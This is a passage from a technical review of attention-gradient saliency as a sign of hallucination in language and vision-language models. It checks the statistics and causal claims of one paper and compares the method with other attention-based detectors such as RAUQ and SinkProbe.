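With this correction, the main version of Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On Llama it scored 0.919, against 0.768 for last-layer attention. But that lead comes entirely from the reading questions, where scores are several times higher than elsewhere. On the other four datasets, two of which involve open-ended writing, attention averages 0.567 and Grad-ELLM 0.550. Grad-ELLM was also slightly behind attention on sufficiency on both models. Results were similar on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where comprehensiveness was almost equal (0.420 against 0.416) and attention was ahead on sufficiency (0.619 against 0.593).

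The gradient's large advantage in image classifiers therefore does not carry over to these decoder-only models. One possible reason is the long path from an attention weight to the output, since Liu and colleagues also found that depth made things worse. The removal tests themselves could be another reason.

### Why masking a token can contradict its product

A removal test doesn't isolate a token's contribution if it masks the token before softmax, because softmax redistributes the token's weight among the other tokens, which also changes the output. In the earlier three-token example, masking the first token raises the logit by about 0.77 (the head's contribution goes from 0.61 to about 1.38), although the product predicts a fall of 0.06. The table also shows the results for the other two tokens.

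| Masked token | Product | Change if only its own weight goes to zero | Change if the other weights grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.06 | −0.06 | +0.77 |
| Second | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.75 |
| Third | −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.19 |

The product is nearly right for the second and third tokens. For the first, it gets both the size and the direction wrong. A short formula shows why. Let ḡ be the average gradient in the row, with each token counted according to its attention weight. In the example, ḡ is 0.61. If nothing else in the network changes, masking token j alters the logit by

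αⱼ · (ḡ − gⱼ) / (1 − αⱼ)

The product compares a token's gradient with zero, while masking compares it with the average of the row. The first token has a gradient of 0.1, so it supports the output slightly, but much less than the tokens that take over its weight when it is masked. Masking it therefore makes the output more likely. Dividing by 1 − αⱼ makes the change larger for tokens with a high weight.

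Attention sinks combine a high weight with a gradient that is often close to zero. Masking a sink with weight αⱼ and a gradient of exactly zero multiplies the head's contribution by 1/(1 − αⱼ), which is 2.5 for a weight of 0.60 and 10 for a weight of 0.90. Such a sink adds no content of its own, but it keeps the rest of the head's output small. Its product score of zero reflects the lack of content but not this damping effect. Of the three tokens, the first changes the logit most when masked but has the smallest absolute product.

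Removal tests differ in which of these effects they include. One of the three methods that Liu and colleagues averaged sets a weight to zero after softmax without rescaling the others, which matches the product's assumption. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights, so their test included competition within softmax. Huang and Chan ran their soft tests twice, once with attention recomputed after each removal and once with the original attention maps fixed. With the maps fixed, which should suit a content-based score, Grad-ELLM still did slightly worse than last-layer attention on Llama (0.566 against 0.569 for sufficiency, and 0.500 against 0.516 for comprehensiveness). Competition within softmax is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for its modest results.

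Deleting the first token from the text may instead leave the head's output almost unchanged. A model whose opening marker is missing forms a new sink at the first position, and that sink could take up most of the old one's weight. The same token can therefore appear slightly helpful, strongly harmful or irrelevant, depending on how the researcher removes it.

For hallucination research, the relevant question is usually which earlier tokens supplied content, and the product suits that question better than masking does. To include the competition as well, researchers can subtract αⱼ · ḡ from each product, which gives αⱼ · (gⱼ − ḡ). This is the gradient with respect to the raw attention score before softmax, which is the score that ABO shifts with its biases. In the example, the three scores become −0.31, 0.49 and −0.18, so the first token now has the correct sign for masking. The correction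 needs no extra backward pass, because ḡ is the sum of the signed products in the row.

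## Do hallucinated tokens have lower saliency than correct ones?

Zhang and colleagues found that hallucinated tokens had on average about half the saliency of correct ones in each of three vision-language models. The gap is too large to be chance. However, these averages fit poorly with the hallucination rates they report from the same analysis, and the comparison doesn't control for a word's position or type. They also ran an experiment to show that low saliency causes hallucinations, but damaging the model in many other ways could have the same effect.

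### The token-level comparison

The analysis covers about 12,000 tokens that LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL-7B generated on POPE and CHAIR. Human annotators labelled each token as correct or hallucinated. For each token, the researchers computed the saliency of the output token immediately before it. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of this saliency for each group.

| Model | Correct tokens | Hallucinated tokens | Difference in means |
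|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.472 ± 0.136 | 0.193 ± 0.087 | 0.279 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.664 ± 0.158 | 0.355 ± 0.103 | 0.309 |
| InternVL-7B | 0.508 ± 0.124 | 0.224 ± 0.095 | 0.284 |

Even if LLaVA contributed only 500 hallucinated tokens, the standard error of their mean would be about 0.004. Tokens from the same caption are not independent, so the true standard error is larger, but hardly large enough to explain a difference of 0.279.

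The researchers also divided the saliency scale into ten equal bands and calculated the share of hallucinated tokens in each. In the lowest band, from 0 to 0.1, the share was 68 to 76 per cent, depending on the model. It fell steadily as saliency rose, reaching 18 to 28 per cent in the highest band, from 0.9 to 1.0. They conclude that hallucinations emerge gradually as saliency falls, without a single threshold.

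The saliency of the user's prompt also differed noticeably between correct and hallucinated tokens. But after analysing 500 samples, Zhang and colleagues concluded that prompt saliency did not significantly affect accuracy and was not the main cause of hallucinations. They give no figures for this, and they report no similar comparison for image tokens. Yet in their conference slides they call saliency between output tokens "the Primary Driver". To support that claim, they would need to show that saliency between output tokens matters more than saliency on the image, the model's only direct evidence about what the image contains.

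The paper also does not report how many tokens were hallucinated, how many annotators there were or how often they agreed. If at least 18 per cent of the tokens in every band were hallucinated, the same must be true of the whole sample. Yet the paper's CHAIR-I scores for the three models range from 7.3 to 13.9 per cent. Either the annotators counted many errors besides absent objects, or the sample contained a higher proportion of hallucinated tokens than ordinary captions do.

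The paper also does not specify how the POPE tokens were scored. The score is undefined for the first word of a reply, which has no output token before it, so the researchers may have scored later words in the reply or used the last token of the prompt.

They added the analysis while replying to reviewers. A search in October 2026 found no independent replication of it and no reviewer comments on the figures.

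### Do the averages fit the hallucination rates?

Zhang and colleagues do not report an AUROC, but we can calculate one from the table if we assume that both groups of scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve:

AUROC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for correct tokens, μ₂ and σ₂ those for hallucinated tokens, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For LLaVA, the fraction is 0.279/0.161 = 1.73, which gives an AUROC of 0.96. The AUROC is 0.95 for Qwen2-VL and 0.97 for InternVL by the same calculation.

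These values would be far above those of other detectors. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* reports 0.766 for its own method on object words from LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports only 0.89 on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, even for a combination of seven detectors and a word's position in the caption.

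The bell-curve assumption also predicts the hallucination rate in each band, and its predictions are wrong at both ends of the range. For LLaVA, a score of 0.9 is about eight standard deviations above the mean for hallucinated tokens. Fewer than one in a million hallucinated tokens should score that high, so the rate in the highest band should be practically zero, but the published rates are 18 to 28 per cent. Only about 8 in 10,000 correct tokens would reach that band, so the published LLaVA rate there may be based on very few tokens.

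A hallucinated token would be about 45 times as likely as a correct one to fall in the lowest saliency band. If at least 18 per cent of the sample was hallucinated, hallucinated tokens should make up at least 91 per cent of that band, but the reported share is at most 76 per cent.

The band rates also limit the AUROC. Let R be the odds of hallucination in the lowest band divided by the odds in the highest. If the rate varies little within each band, the AUROC cannot exceed √R/(1 + √R). The most favourable combination of the published rates, 76 and 18 per cent, gives R = 3.17/0.22 = 14.4 and a limit of 0.79.

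By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for distributions of any shape, the means and standard deviations imply an AUROC of at least 0.73 for Qwen2-VL, 0.75 for LLaVA and 0.77 for InternVL. If both sets of figures are right, the true AUROC must lie between about 0.73 and 0.79. Saliency would still be useful for detecting hallucinated tokens, but not notably better than other detectors. AUROCs in this range would require oddly shaped distributions, so the two sets of figures probably describe different things.

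There are several possible explanations:

- The researchers may have rescaled the scores. Stretching all of them by the same amount would move tokens between bands but keep them in the same order, which would leave the AUROC unchanged. Rescaling each caption separately could change the order.
- The distributions may have heavy tails. Up to 1.5 per cent of LLaVA's hallucinated tokens could score 0.9 or more without contradicting the published mean and standard deviation. This could account for the highest band, but a steady decline across all ten bands would require many exceptions, and a standard deviation of 0.087 leaves little room for them.
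- The standard deviations may describe averages over captions instead of single tokens. Averaging reduces spread. If the standard deviations for single tokens were twice as large, the implied AUROC for LLaVA would fall from 0.96 to 0.81.
- The two analyses may have used different tokens, for example all words for the means and only object words for the bands.

The size of the scores suggests some additional scaling. If the norm in the paper's formula is the usual one, the squares of all the entries in a layer's table add up to 1. A score of 0.9 would then require one entry out of hundreds of thousands to account for 81 per cent of that total. This might happen in the last layer, where only one row has non-zero gradients, but it is hard to believe of an average over many layers. Normalising each row separately would make such scores more plausible.

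### How many flagged tokens would be wrong?

Suppose the bell curves are accurate and a program flags every LLaVA token with a saliency below 0.30. It would catch about 89 per cent of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flag about 10 per cent of correct ones. If 50 of a text's 1,000 tokens were hallucinated, the program would flag about 45 of them and about 98 of the 950 correct tokens, so only 31 per cent of the flagged tokens would be hallucinated.

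The table shows this result and the results for two other thresholds. The last column assumes that 25 per cent of the tokens are hallucinated. Chen and colleagues found about that rate among LLaVA-1.5-7B's object words when they counted only the first mention of each object.

| Threshold | Hallucinated tokens caught | Correct tokens flagged | Flags that are right, 5% hallucinated | Flags that are right, 25% hallucinated |
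|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 53% | 2% | 55% | 89% |
| 0.30 | 89% | 10% | 31% | 74% |
| 0.40 | 99% | 30% | 15% | 53% |

Checking only object words therefore makes the flags much more reliable. The threshold also has to suit the model. At 0.30, the program would catch only about 30 per cent of Qwen2-VL's hallucinated tokens, because that model's scores are higher overall.

The results would be worse if the true AUROC were 0.75, as the band rates suggest. With two equally wide bell curves, a threshold that flags 10 per cent of correct tokens would catch about 37 per cent of hallucinated ones. At a hallucination rate of 5 per cent, about 16 per cent of the flagged tokens would actually be hallucinated.

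The published band rates also depend on how common hallucinations were in the sample. Suppose half of the sampled tokens were hallucinated and the rate in the lowest band was 72 per cent. In ordinary text with 5 per cent hallucinated tokens, the rate in that band would be about 12 per cent. A token with saliency below 0.1 would be more than twice as likely to be hallucinated as the average token, but most tokens in the band would still be correct.

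### Hallucinations with high saliency

Zhang and colleagues write that hallucinated tokens "overwhelmingly" have low saliency, but they acknowledge several exceptions. In one, Qwen2-VL-7B gave a wrong answer with high saliency when the correct answer was "a traffic cone". They suggest that a wrong token can have high saliency when the model is confident in it, and attribute this confidence to training that rewards plausible answers over admitting ignorance.

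Their other explanation is for the opposite error. When the context is ambiguous or incomplete, a model may write something acceptable that has little connection to the preceding text, and a saliency filter may reject it. That would be a correct token with low saliency, so it does not explain the traffic cone.

The exceptions may also be more common than a few examples suggest. According to the band rates, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tokens with the highest saliency were hallucinated. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar failure for attention to the image. In its example, a model wrongly answered "yes" even though its attention to the image peaked at the layer where it was most confident in that answer.

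Errors should have high saliency when a model infers an object from its own text. After writing "a table with plates, knives and", it may add "forks" because that word often comes next in such a list, even if the photograph shows none. The false word then depends heavily on the preceding words. Chen and colleagues suggest that vision-language models often make this mistake late in a caption, when they infer further objects from those already mentioned.

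To identify such errors, they replaced the photograph with a plain gray image and checked whether the model still predicted the same false word. If it did, the error probably came from the text. Comparing the saliency of these errors with that of errors that depend on the image would test Zhang and colleagues' explanation. If hallucinations come from forgetting the previous text, few should both persist without the image and have high saliency on that text.

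### Is it the error, or the position?

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *IKOD*, studied eight vision-language models on 500 photographs and found that hallucinated objects appeared 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in the caption than real ones. If saliency on the preceding word falls as the text grows, position could explain some or all of the difference in saliency between hallucinated and correct words.

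Saliency might fall as the output gets longer because every new word adds to the softmax total, leaving a smaller share for each earlier token. Yang and colleagues use this dilution to explain why attention to the image declines during a caption, and it can also affect the preceding word. Suppose that word has an exponentiated score of 4, each other output word has 0.2, and the image and prompt together have 6. With 10 words written, the preceding word's attention weight is 4/11.8, or 0.34. With 100 words written, it is 4/29.8, or 0.13. If its gradient stays the same, its saliency falls by more than half, even though its score relative to the other tokens has not changed.

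A word's position alone is a good detector of hallucination. Chen and colleagues ranked the object words that LLaVA-1.5-7B generated for 5,000 photographs by how late they first appeared, and obtained an AUROC of 0.83. This is higher than the saliency AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79 that would reconcile the two sets of saliency figures. If saliency performs in that range, position could account for all of its performance, but position could not fully explain an AUROC of 0.96.

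The attention-based method most similar to the saliency score is *PAS* (2025), which adds up a word's attention to all the caption text before it. Chen and colleagues tested how much this sum depends on position by either deleting the sentences before an object word or replacing them with neutral text. Deletion removed the sentences' content and moved the word earlier in the caption, while replacement removed most of the content but left the word in roughly the same place. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the change in position accounted for about 98 per cent of the fall in the score after deletion.

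*PAS* treats high attention to previous text as a sign of hallucination, while Zhang and colleagues treat low saliency on that text as a sign. Both findings can be true, because as a caption grows, its text as a whole can take a larger share of the attention while each word takes a smaller one. A late word would then look suspicious by both measures because of its position.

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing averages can be misleading for attention to the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, words for real objects attended more to the image on average than words for hallucinated ones. But among words at the same position, those for hallucinated objects usually attended to the image as much or more. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when data are split into groups. It arises here because early words attend more to the image and are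 also more often correct.

The same thing could happen with saliency, as in this invented example:

| | Correct tokens | Hallucinated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean saliency, early in the caption | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Mean saliency, late in the caption | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Share of tokens that come early | 80% | 20% |
| Overall mean saliency | 0.44 | 0.28 |

Hallucinated tokens have higher saliency at both positions but a much lower overall mean.

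One example in the paper by Zhang and colleagues is evidence against a pure position effect. In a longer text, the hallucinated word "few" in the third sentence had lower saliency than two correct words, "preparing" in the first sentence and "significant" in the fourth. If position were the only factor, "significant" would have had the lowest saliency of the three. But this is a single text, and the three words are of different kinds.

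Chen and colleagues also weakened the link between position and error by asking LLaVA to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, which made hallucinations appear earlier. The *PAS* score then did little better than chance. If the saliency score still detected hallucinations with this prompt, that would be good evidence that it measures more than position.

### Word type, word fragments and probability

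Many words in a caption are almost determined by the word before them, as "of" nearly always follows "in front". Such words probably have high saliency on the preceding token, and annotators would rarely mark them as hallucinated. Hallucinated tokens are more likely to be nouns, colours and numbers, which are harder to predict from the preceding word. If the sample includes every kind of word, grammar alone could therefore produce a difference in saliency between hallucinated and correct tokens.

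Suppose 85 per cent of LLaVA's correct tokens are easily predicted words, punctuation and word endings, with a mean saliency of 0.516, and the other 15 per cent are content words with a mean of 0.22. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.085, the correct tokens together have a mean of 0.472 and a standard deviation of 0.136, which match the published figures. But the correct content words would average only 0.027 more than the hallucinated tokens, and saliency would separate the two with an AUROC of only about 0.59. This is an extreme case, since 85 per cent is a high share, but the published figures do not rule it out.

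Repeated mentions cause a similar problem. Zohrabi and colleagues found that captions mention real objects several times more often than hallucinated ones, and that models attend more to the image when they first mention an object. When they compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in image attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared. Later mentions may also depend more on the preceding text, which would raise the average saliency of correct words.

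Word fragments can affect the saliency of both hallucinated and correct tokens. If the tokenizer splits "wallpaper" into "wall" and "paper", the second token depends strongly on the first, whether or not the photograph shows wallpaper. Chen and colleagues and Zohrabi and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the first token of each object name, but the saliency comparison apparently covers every generated token.

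Longer errors have the same problem. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh analysed text-only models whose hallucinated passages were typically six to eight tokens long. Prediction entropy detected the first token of a passage with an AUROC close to 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens was only slightly above 0.5. Once a model has written a false beginning, the rest may follow naturally from it. Saliency might also miss these later tokens, because they depend on the false words just before them.

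Token probability probably matters too, although its direct effect on the gradient would work against the hypothesis. In tests by Chen and colleagues, low probability predicted hallucination among LLaVA-1.5-7B's object words with an AUROC of 0.72.

Probability could still explain the published result indirectly, because words that follow naturally from the preceding text tend to have both high probability and high saliency. Zhang and colleagues also assume that saliency rises with confidence when they explain high-saliency errors. If it does, low saliency might mostly reflect low probability, which the model already outputs without a backward pass.

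A fairer comparison would test whether saliency still differs between correct and hallucinated words matched by position and probability, using only the first token of each object's first mention.

### Does low saliency cause hallucinations?

The paper's claims vary in strength. The abstract calls low saliency a "decisive pattern" and the list of contributions claims "a direct causal link", but the conclusion says only that hallucinations "frequently correlate" with weak saliency. The slides also say that a collapse in saliency "precedes" hallucination.

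The token-level comparison does not show that saliency collapses before the error. The researchers compute each score from the token being examined, so a low score coincides with the error. Low saliency on the correct words leading up to a hallucination would be better evidence of gradual forgetting, but in the example with "few", the correct words before and after it had higher saliency.

Low saliency also may not mean that the model has forgotten anything. The formula probably implies that "blue" and "white" share the same attention weights when they compete for the next position, so any difference in their saliency comes from how each word relates to the context. Low saliency would then be a sign that the text supports a word poorly.

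The only direct evidence for a causal effect is an experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues selected correct tokens with a saliency above 0.45 and multiplied each one's "saliency output in the decoder" by a factor between 0.2 and 1.0. The last row of the table comes from another part of the paper and shows the ordinary model without correction.

| Scaling factor | CHAIR-S | POPE F1 | POPE accuracy |
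|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 35.6 | 87.0 | 87.5 |
| 0.8 | 37.9 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| 0.6 | 42.1 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| 0.4 | 47.8 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| 0.2 | 56.0 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| Ordinary model | 48.0 | 85.4 | 84.0 |

CHAIR-S rose from 35.6 to 56.0 per cent. But the first row is identical to the results for the researchers' full correction method, which rejects low-saliency words and strengthens attention to recent ones, so the experiment seems to have started from the corrected model. Reducing the factor to 0.4 only brought CHAIR-S back to the ordinary model's level. Of the total rise of 20 points, only 8 were above that level.

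It is also unclear what the researchers scaled. Saliency is calculated after the model has run, and the model doesn't use it to choose words, so changing it can't affect the text unless that also changes something that does. They may have reduced the attention weights from later words to the selected tokens. They may instead have reduced the output of the attention layers at those positions, which would also weaken information from the image. Or they may have lowered the saliency scores used by the rejection method, and then the experiment would test that method rather than the model's memory.

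The timing does not help decide between these. The researchers applied the scaling "after generating the target token", so it could affect only later words. That makes sense for captions, but the first word of a POPE reply, which decides the answer, has no earlier output tokens to scale. The fall in POPE accuracy from 87.5 to 83.8 per cent therefore suggests the intervention did something other than weaken the model's use of its previous text.

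Another problem is that the intervention may have disrupted more than half of the correct words in each caption. LLaVA's correct tokens had a mean saliency of 0.472 and a standard deviation of 0.136, so about 56 per cent would score above 0.45 if the scores followed a bell curve. If the intervention changed the selected words themselves, the test was also one-sided, because a correct word can only stay correct or become wrong.

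Damaging almost any useful signal this much would probably increase errors, and the paper's results suggest that strengthening the signal can too. When Zhang and colleagues doubled attention to recent words as part of their correction method, CHAIR-S rose from 35.6 to 50.2 and POPE accuracy fell to 57.8 per cent. Too much attention to previous text lowered POPE accuracy at least as much as too little did, which fits a general disruption of the model better than a specific effect of low saliency.

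A stronger experiment would reduce the attention weights on high-saliency tokens and compare this with an equal reduction on tokens that have similar attention weights but small gradients. It would start from the unmodified model, apply the same intervention before correct and hallucinated words, and report caption length and the share of real objects mentioned. The causal claim would be supported if hallucinations increased much more in the high-saliency condition while the captions otherwise remained normal.

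## How does it compare with other internal signs of hallucination?

Attention–gradient saliency needs a backward pass, which is worth computing only if it finds errors that attention weights alone would miss. Zhang and colleagues justify the gradient by saying that attention maps show no pattern, but other researchers have found clear differences in attention between correct and hallucinated words, in captions and in text-only models. When two groups replaced attention with a gradient-based signal inside an existing detector, the results changed little in most tests.

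### Attention to the text already written

*AdaIAT* measured attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B as the model described 10,000 photographs in detail. For each object word, the paper took the attention row that predicted the word and averaged its weights on the caption tokens so far. In layers 5 to 18, this average was typically 1.5 to 2.5 times as high for real objects as for hallucinated ones. The gap was larger than the one for attention to the image.

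This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because an average over 31,000 tokens can reveal a difference that is invisible in their one pair of maps. Their two attention maps also had to look alike if they came from the same run. Positions can't read from later ones, so their attention rows stay the same as the caption grows, and the map for a later word contains the map for an earlier word with a few rows added at the bottom. A saliency map changes throughout, because all its gradients start from the output word, which differs between maps. Saliency maps would therefore look more distinctive in such a comparison even if they were no better at separating correct words from hallucinated ones.

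Mean saliency in the ICLR paper was 1.9 to 2.4 times as high for correct tokens as for hallucinated ones. *AdaIAT* found about the same ratio for attention, so the size of the gap isn't evidence that adding the gradient helps. The two ratios come from different tokens and formulas, and neither shows how much the values for correct and hallucinated tokens overlap, so comparing them can't show which signal detects errors better.

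A word's position in the caption may explain much of the attention result. *AdaIAT* pools words from all parts of the caption, and hallucinated objects tend to come late, when more words share the attention. The table applies the dilution example from the previous section to three points in a caption, using invented values in the last two columns.

| Words already written | Total attention to the caption | Average per caption word | Attention to image and prompt | Real objects at this point | Hallucinated objects at this point |
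|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.049 | 0.51 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.014 | 0.30 | 40% | 40% |
| 90 | 0.78 | 0.009 | 0.22 | 20% | 50% |

In this example, real and hallucinated objects at the same position have exactly the same attention. But the average attention per caption word is 0.027 for real objects and 0.015 for hallucinated ones, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio for the image and prompt is 1.3. Both ratios fall within the ranges that *AdaIAT* reports, so its findings do not yet show that attention differs between real and hallucinated objects at the same position.

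Attention in the predicting row has another limitation. Competing candidates for the next word share this row, so attention can show that an error is likely at this point but not which candidate is wrong. The gradient differs between candidates, so the product of attention and gradient could in principle distinguish them. This is the clearest reason to expect the gradient to help, but neither paper compares attention and saliency on competing candidates.

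### Attention to the image

Researchers have often attributed hallucinated objects to too little attention to the image. *AdaIAT* gives this some support, finding that attention to the image is typically 1 to 1.5 times as high for real objects as for hallucinated ones. But *Same Attention, Different Truths* found no systematic difference in the same model, using captions of 500 photographs.

The two studies measured different layers. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, object words attend mostly to text in layers 3 to 19 and mostly to the image in layers 20 to 27. It compared real and hallucinated objects in the later range, whereas *AdaIAT* plotted layers 5 to 18. *AdaIAT* also prompted for a detailed description, while *Same Attention, Different Truths* asked only for a description, so its captions may have been shorter, with less room for a position effect. Zohrabi and colleagues also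 found no shortfall in attention to the image for hallucinated objects when they compared words at the same position. The evidence for a general lack of attention to the image is therefore weak.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* then examined how the model represented the image regions it attended to. It used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a vector from the middle of the network to show which words the vector most resembles. When the model correctly wrote "suitcase", the vectors of the most attended regions decoded to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it wrongly wrote "cell phone", the most attended region was a blurry patch whose vector did not decode to that object.

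They also masked the most attended regions and generated the caption again. In about two thirds of the hallucinations, the false object disappeared, which suggests that the model had misread something in the image. In the other third, the object stayed in the caption and the model's attention moved elsewhere. The researchers attribute these cases to context, since a kitchen, for example, makes a microwave likely.

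These two kinds of error should look different in a saliency map. A misread patch contributes to the false word, so its attention–gradient product may be high, and Zhang and colleagues' normalisation could then lower the score of the previous text. An error that comes from the context should instead have high saliency on the prompt or the earlier words. If so, low saliency on the previous text would mostly detect misread images, and the explanation that the model had forgotten its own words would be wrong in those cases.

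*When Looking Is Not Enough* gives an example of a confident error with high image attention. It also analyses wrong answers to yes/no questions from MME by reading out the answer each layer would have given. The layer with the most image attention gave the right answer in only 7.7 per cent of these cases.

Its alternative signal is the "high-frequency energy" of the attention map, which measures how sharply attention changes between neighbouring image patches. The layer with the lowest energy gave the right answer in 43 per cent of the cases, which is far above 7.7 per cent but below the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing between yes and no. The energy also depends on the amount of attention, because doubling every image weight doubles the energy. The comparison includes only wrong answers, so it can't show whether either signal separates wrong answers from right ones. It does show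 that a model can attend strongly to an image and still answer wrongly.

### Attention to the preceding word in text-only models

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) report the closest text-only counterpart to the saliency hypothesis in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B what King Henry is holding in the portrait of Henry VIII. The model's answer included a falcon, but the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer except at "falcon", where its attention dropped sharply.

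Most other heads attended little to the preceding token at any point. Averaging over all heads largely removed the difference between correct and incorrect answers, which was clear in the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token. The difference was limited to the two most recent tokens and was larger for the last one. If vision-language models behave similarly, Zhang and colleagues may have seen no pattern in attention maps partly because of which heads they displayed or averaged.

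Vazhentsev and colleagues turned this observation into a detector called RAUQ. In each layer, it selects the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token and computes a confidence for token i:

cᵢ = s · pᵢ + (1 − s) · aᵢ · cᵢ₋₁

Here p is the token's probability, a is the selected head's attention to the preceding token, and s is a fixed share, set to 0.2 for base models (models without training to follow instructions). For the first token, c is simply p. If a token has a probability of 0.6, the previous confidence was 0.9 and the attention weight is 0.5, the new confidence is 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.48. With an attention weight of 0.1, it would be 0.19. For each layer in the middle third of the model, RAUQ averages the negative logarithm of these values over the answer. It then takes the highest average, so it scores whole answers instead of single tokens.

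The researchers tested it on question answering, summarisation and translation, mainly with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as a user discards the most suspect ones, up to half of the total. A PRR of 0 is equivalent to discarding at random, and 1 to discarding in the ideal order. PRR values are not comparable with AUROCs. The table shows averages over twelve datasets for Llama-3.1-8B.

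| Score | Mean PRR |
|---|---|
| Attention Score, all tokens and heads | 0.069 |
| Attention Score, answer tokens only | 0.101 |
| Attention Score, answer tokens and selected heads | 0.144 |
| Probability × attention | 0.322 |
| RAUQ without attention | 0.330 |
| RAUQ without the previous confidence | 0.388 |
| RAUQ | 0.413 |

Attention Score, which Sriramanan and colleagues published in 2024, uses attention weights alone and performs poorly here, even with the selected heads. Adding attention to RAUQ raises its result from 0.330 to 0.413, so attention appears to contain information that the token probabilities don't. Multiplying probability by attention does worse than a weighted sum of the two (0.322 against 0.388), but better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test (0.645 against 0.550). These quantities differ from attention and its gradient, but the result is another reason not to assume that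 multiplying is always best.

The evidence for attention is weaker in models trained to follow instructions, which include most chatbots. For these models, the researchers set s to 0.9 and replaced the probability with a confidence measure based on entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary). If that measure stays constant through an answer, raising the attention weight from 0 to 1 increases RAUQ's confidence by only about 11 per cent. RAUQ still had the best average result on these models, but most of its signal must have come from the entropy.

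A low attention weight was a better general warning than a drop from the usual level, at least for these whole-answer scores. Subtracting the average of the last five attention weights lowered the mean PRR from 0.413 to 0.366, and dividing by the running average lowered it to 0.289. Both methods lost the most on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, though subtraction helped slightly on four of the seven sets of questions.

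RAUQ also misses some errors. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, most of the wrong answers it rated as most certain repeated common false beliefs. A false statement that appears often in the training data can follow naturally from the words before it, so saliency on the previous text would probably miss it too.

### Attention sinks and trained detectors

When a head attends less to the preceding word, its attention must go elsewhere, perhaps often to an attention sink. Binkowski and colleagues use sinks in a detector called SinkProbe. For each head, they compute the average attention that every token receives from itself and later positions. They keep each head's few highest averages and train a logistic regression on them to estimate the probability that the answer is wrong.

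The training requires labelled answers. To label them, Binkowski and colleagues had another language model compare each answer with a reference, and they checked some of the labels by hand. They tested four text-only models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on seven datasets covering factual questions, reading comprehension and mathematics. The AUROCs ranged from about 0.76 to 0.90. SinkProbe did better than six other attention-based detectors in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, but most of its leads were smaller than the variation between test folds.

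The comparison also includes Attention Score, which averages the logarithm of each position's attention to itself. This is the closest attention-only equivalent of the single-entry saliency statistic, which probably also comes from the map's diagonal. Like saliency, Attention Score tends to be lower for hallucinated answers. It needs no labels, and its AUROCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.77. Training a logistic regression on the same kind of attention values improved the AUROC in every combination, by 0.04 to 0.15.

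Much of this improvement probably comes from giving heads different weights. When Binkowski and colleagues forced SinkProbe's logistic regression to use few inputs, it kept between 1 and 4 per cent of them. For Llama-3.2-3B on grade-school mathematics, it kept 38 of 6,720 values. This fits Vazhentsev and colleagues' finding that only a few heads are informative. LVLMs-Saliency weights all heads equally, so selecting heads might improve it more than changing the fusion rule would.

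SinkProbe's results also suggest that gradients could help. SinkProbe uses only attention weights, but the layers it relied on most tended to be those where heads produced longer output vectors for hallucinated answers than for correct ones. Binkowski and colleagues connect this with sinks that have long value vectors. The attention gradient, g · vⱼ, depends on the value vector, so multiplying attention by its gradient might capture this difference more directly. However, the pattern is a correlation and did not hold in every layer.

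Some text-only results suggest the opposite of the saliency hypothesis. Lookback Lens (Chuang et al., 2024) compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far. Binkowski and colleagues associate a high share of attention to the answer with hallucination, whereas *AdaIAT* associates low attention to the caption with hallucination. The tasks may explain the difference. In a summary, the evidence is in the source document, and a model that relies on its own text may drift from it. In captioning, *AdaIAT* argues, the earlier part of the caption already contains visual information in a form the language model can easily use. Lookback Lens and RAUQ do not contradict each other, because a model can attend less to the preceding word while attending more to its answer as a whole.

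Results from trained detectors need careful checking, because a detector can learn regularities of a dataset instead of signs of error. *When the Wrong Key Wins* tested this with a detector trained on the hidden vectors of Mistral-7B, using questions about scientists. The detector's AUROC was 0.867 when questions about the same person could appear in both the training and test data, but only 0.681 when they could not. RAUQ has less opportunity to learn such regularities. It did slightly worse than trained detectors on the kind of data they were trained on, but much better on other data.

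### Replacing attention with gradients

Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the attention weights in RAUQ with scores from layer integrated gradients, a path method like the one in *Self-Attention Attribution*. The mean PRR fell by 0.4 per cent. They present this as a way to apply RAUQ to models without ordinary attention weights. The result also shows that a gradient-based signal can carry much the same information as attention weights, and that including the gradient does not automatically improve a detector. However, the scores described the output of the attention heads as a whole, so the experiment did not test replacing an attention weight with its own attention–gradient product.

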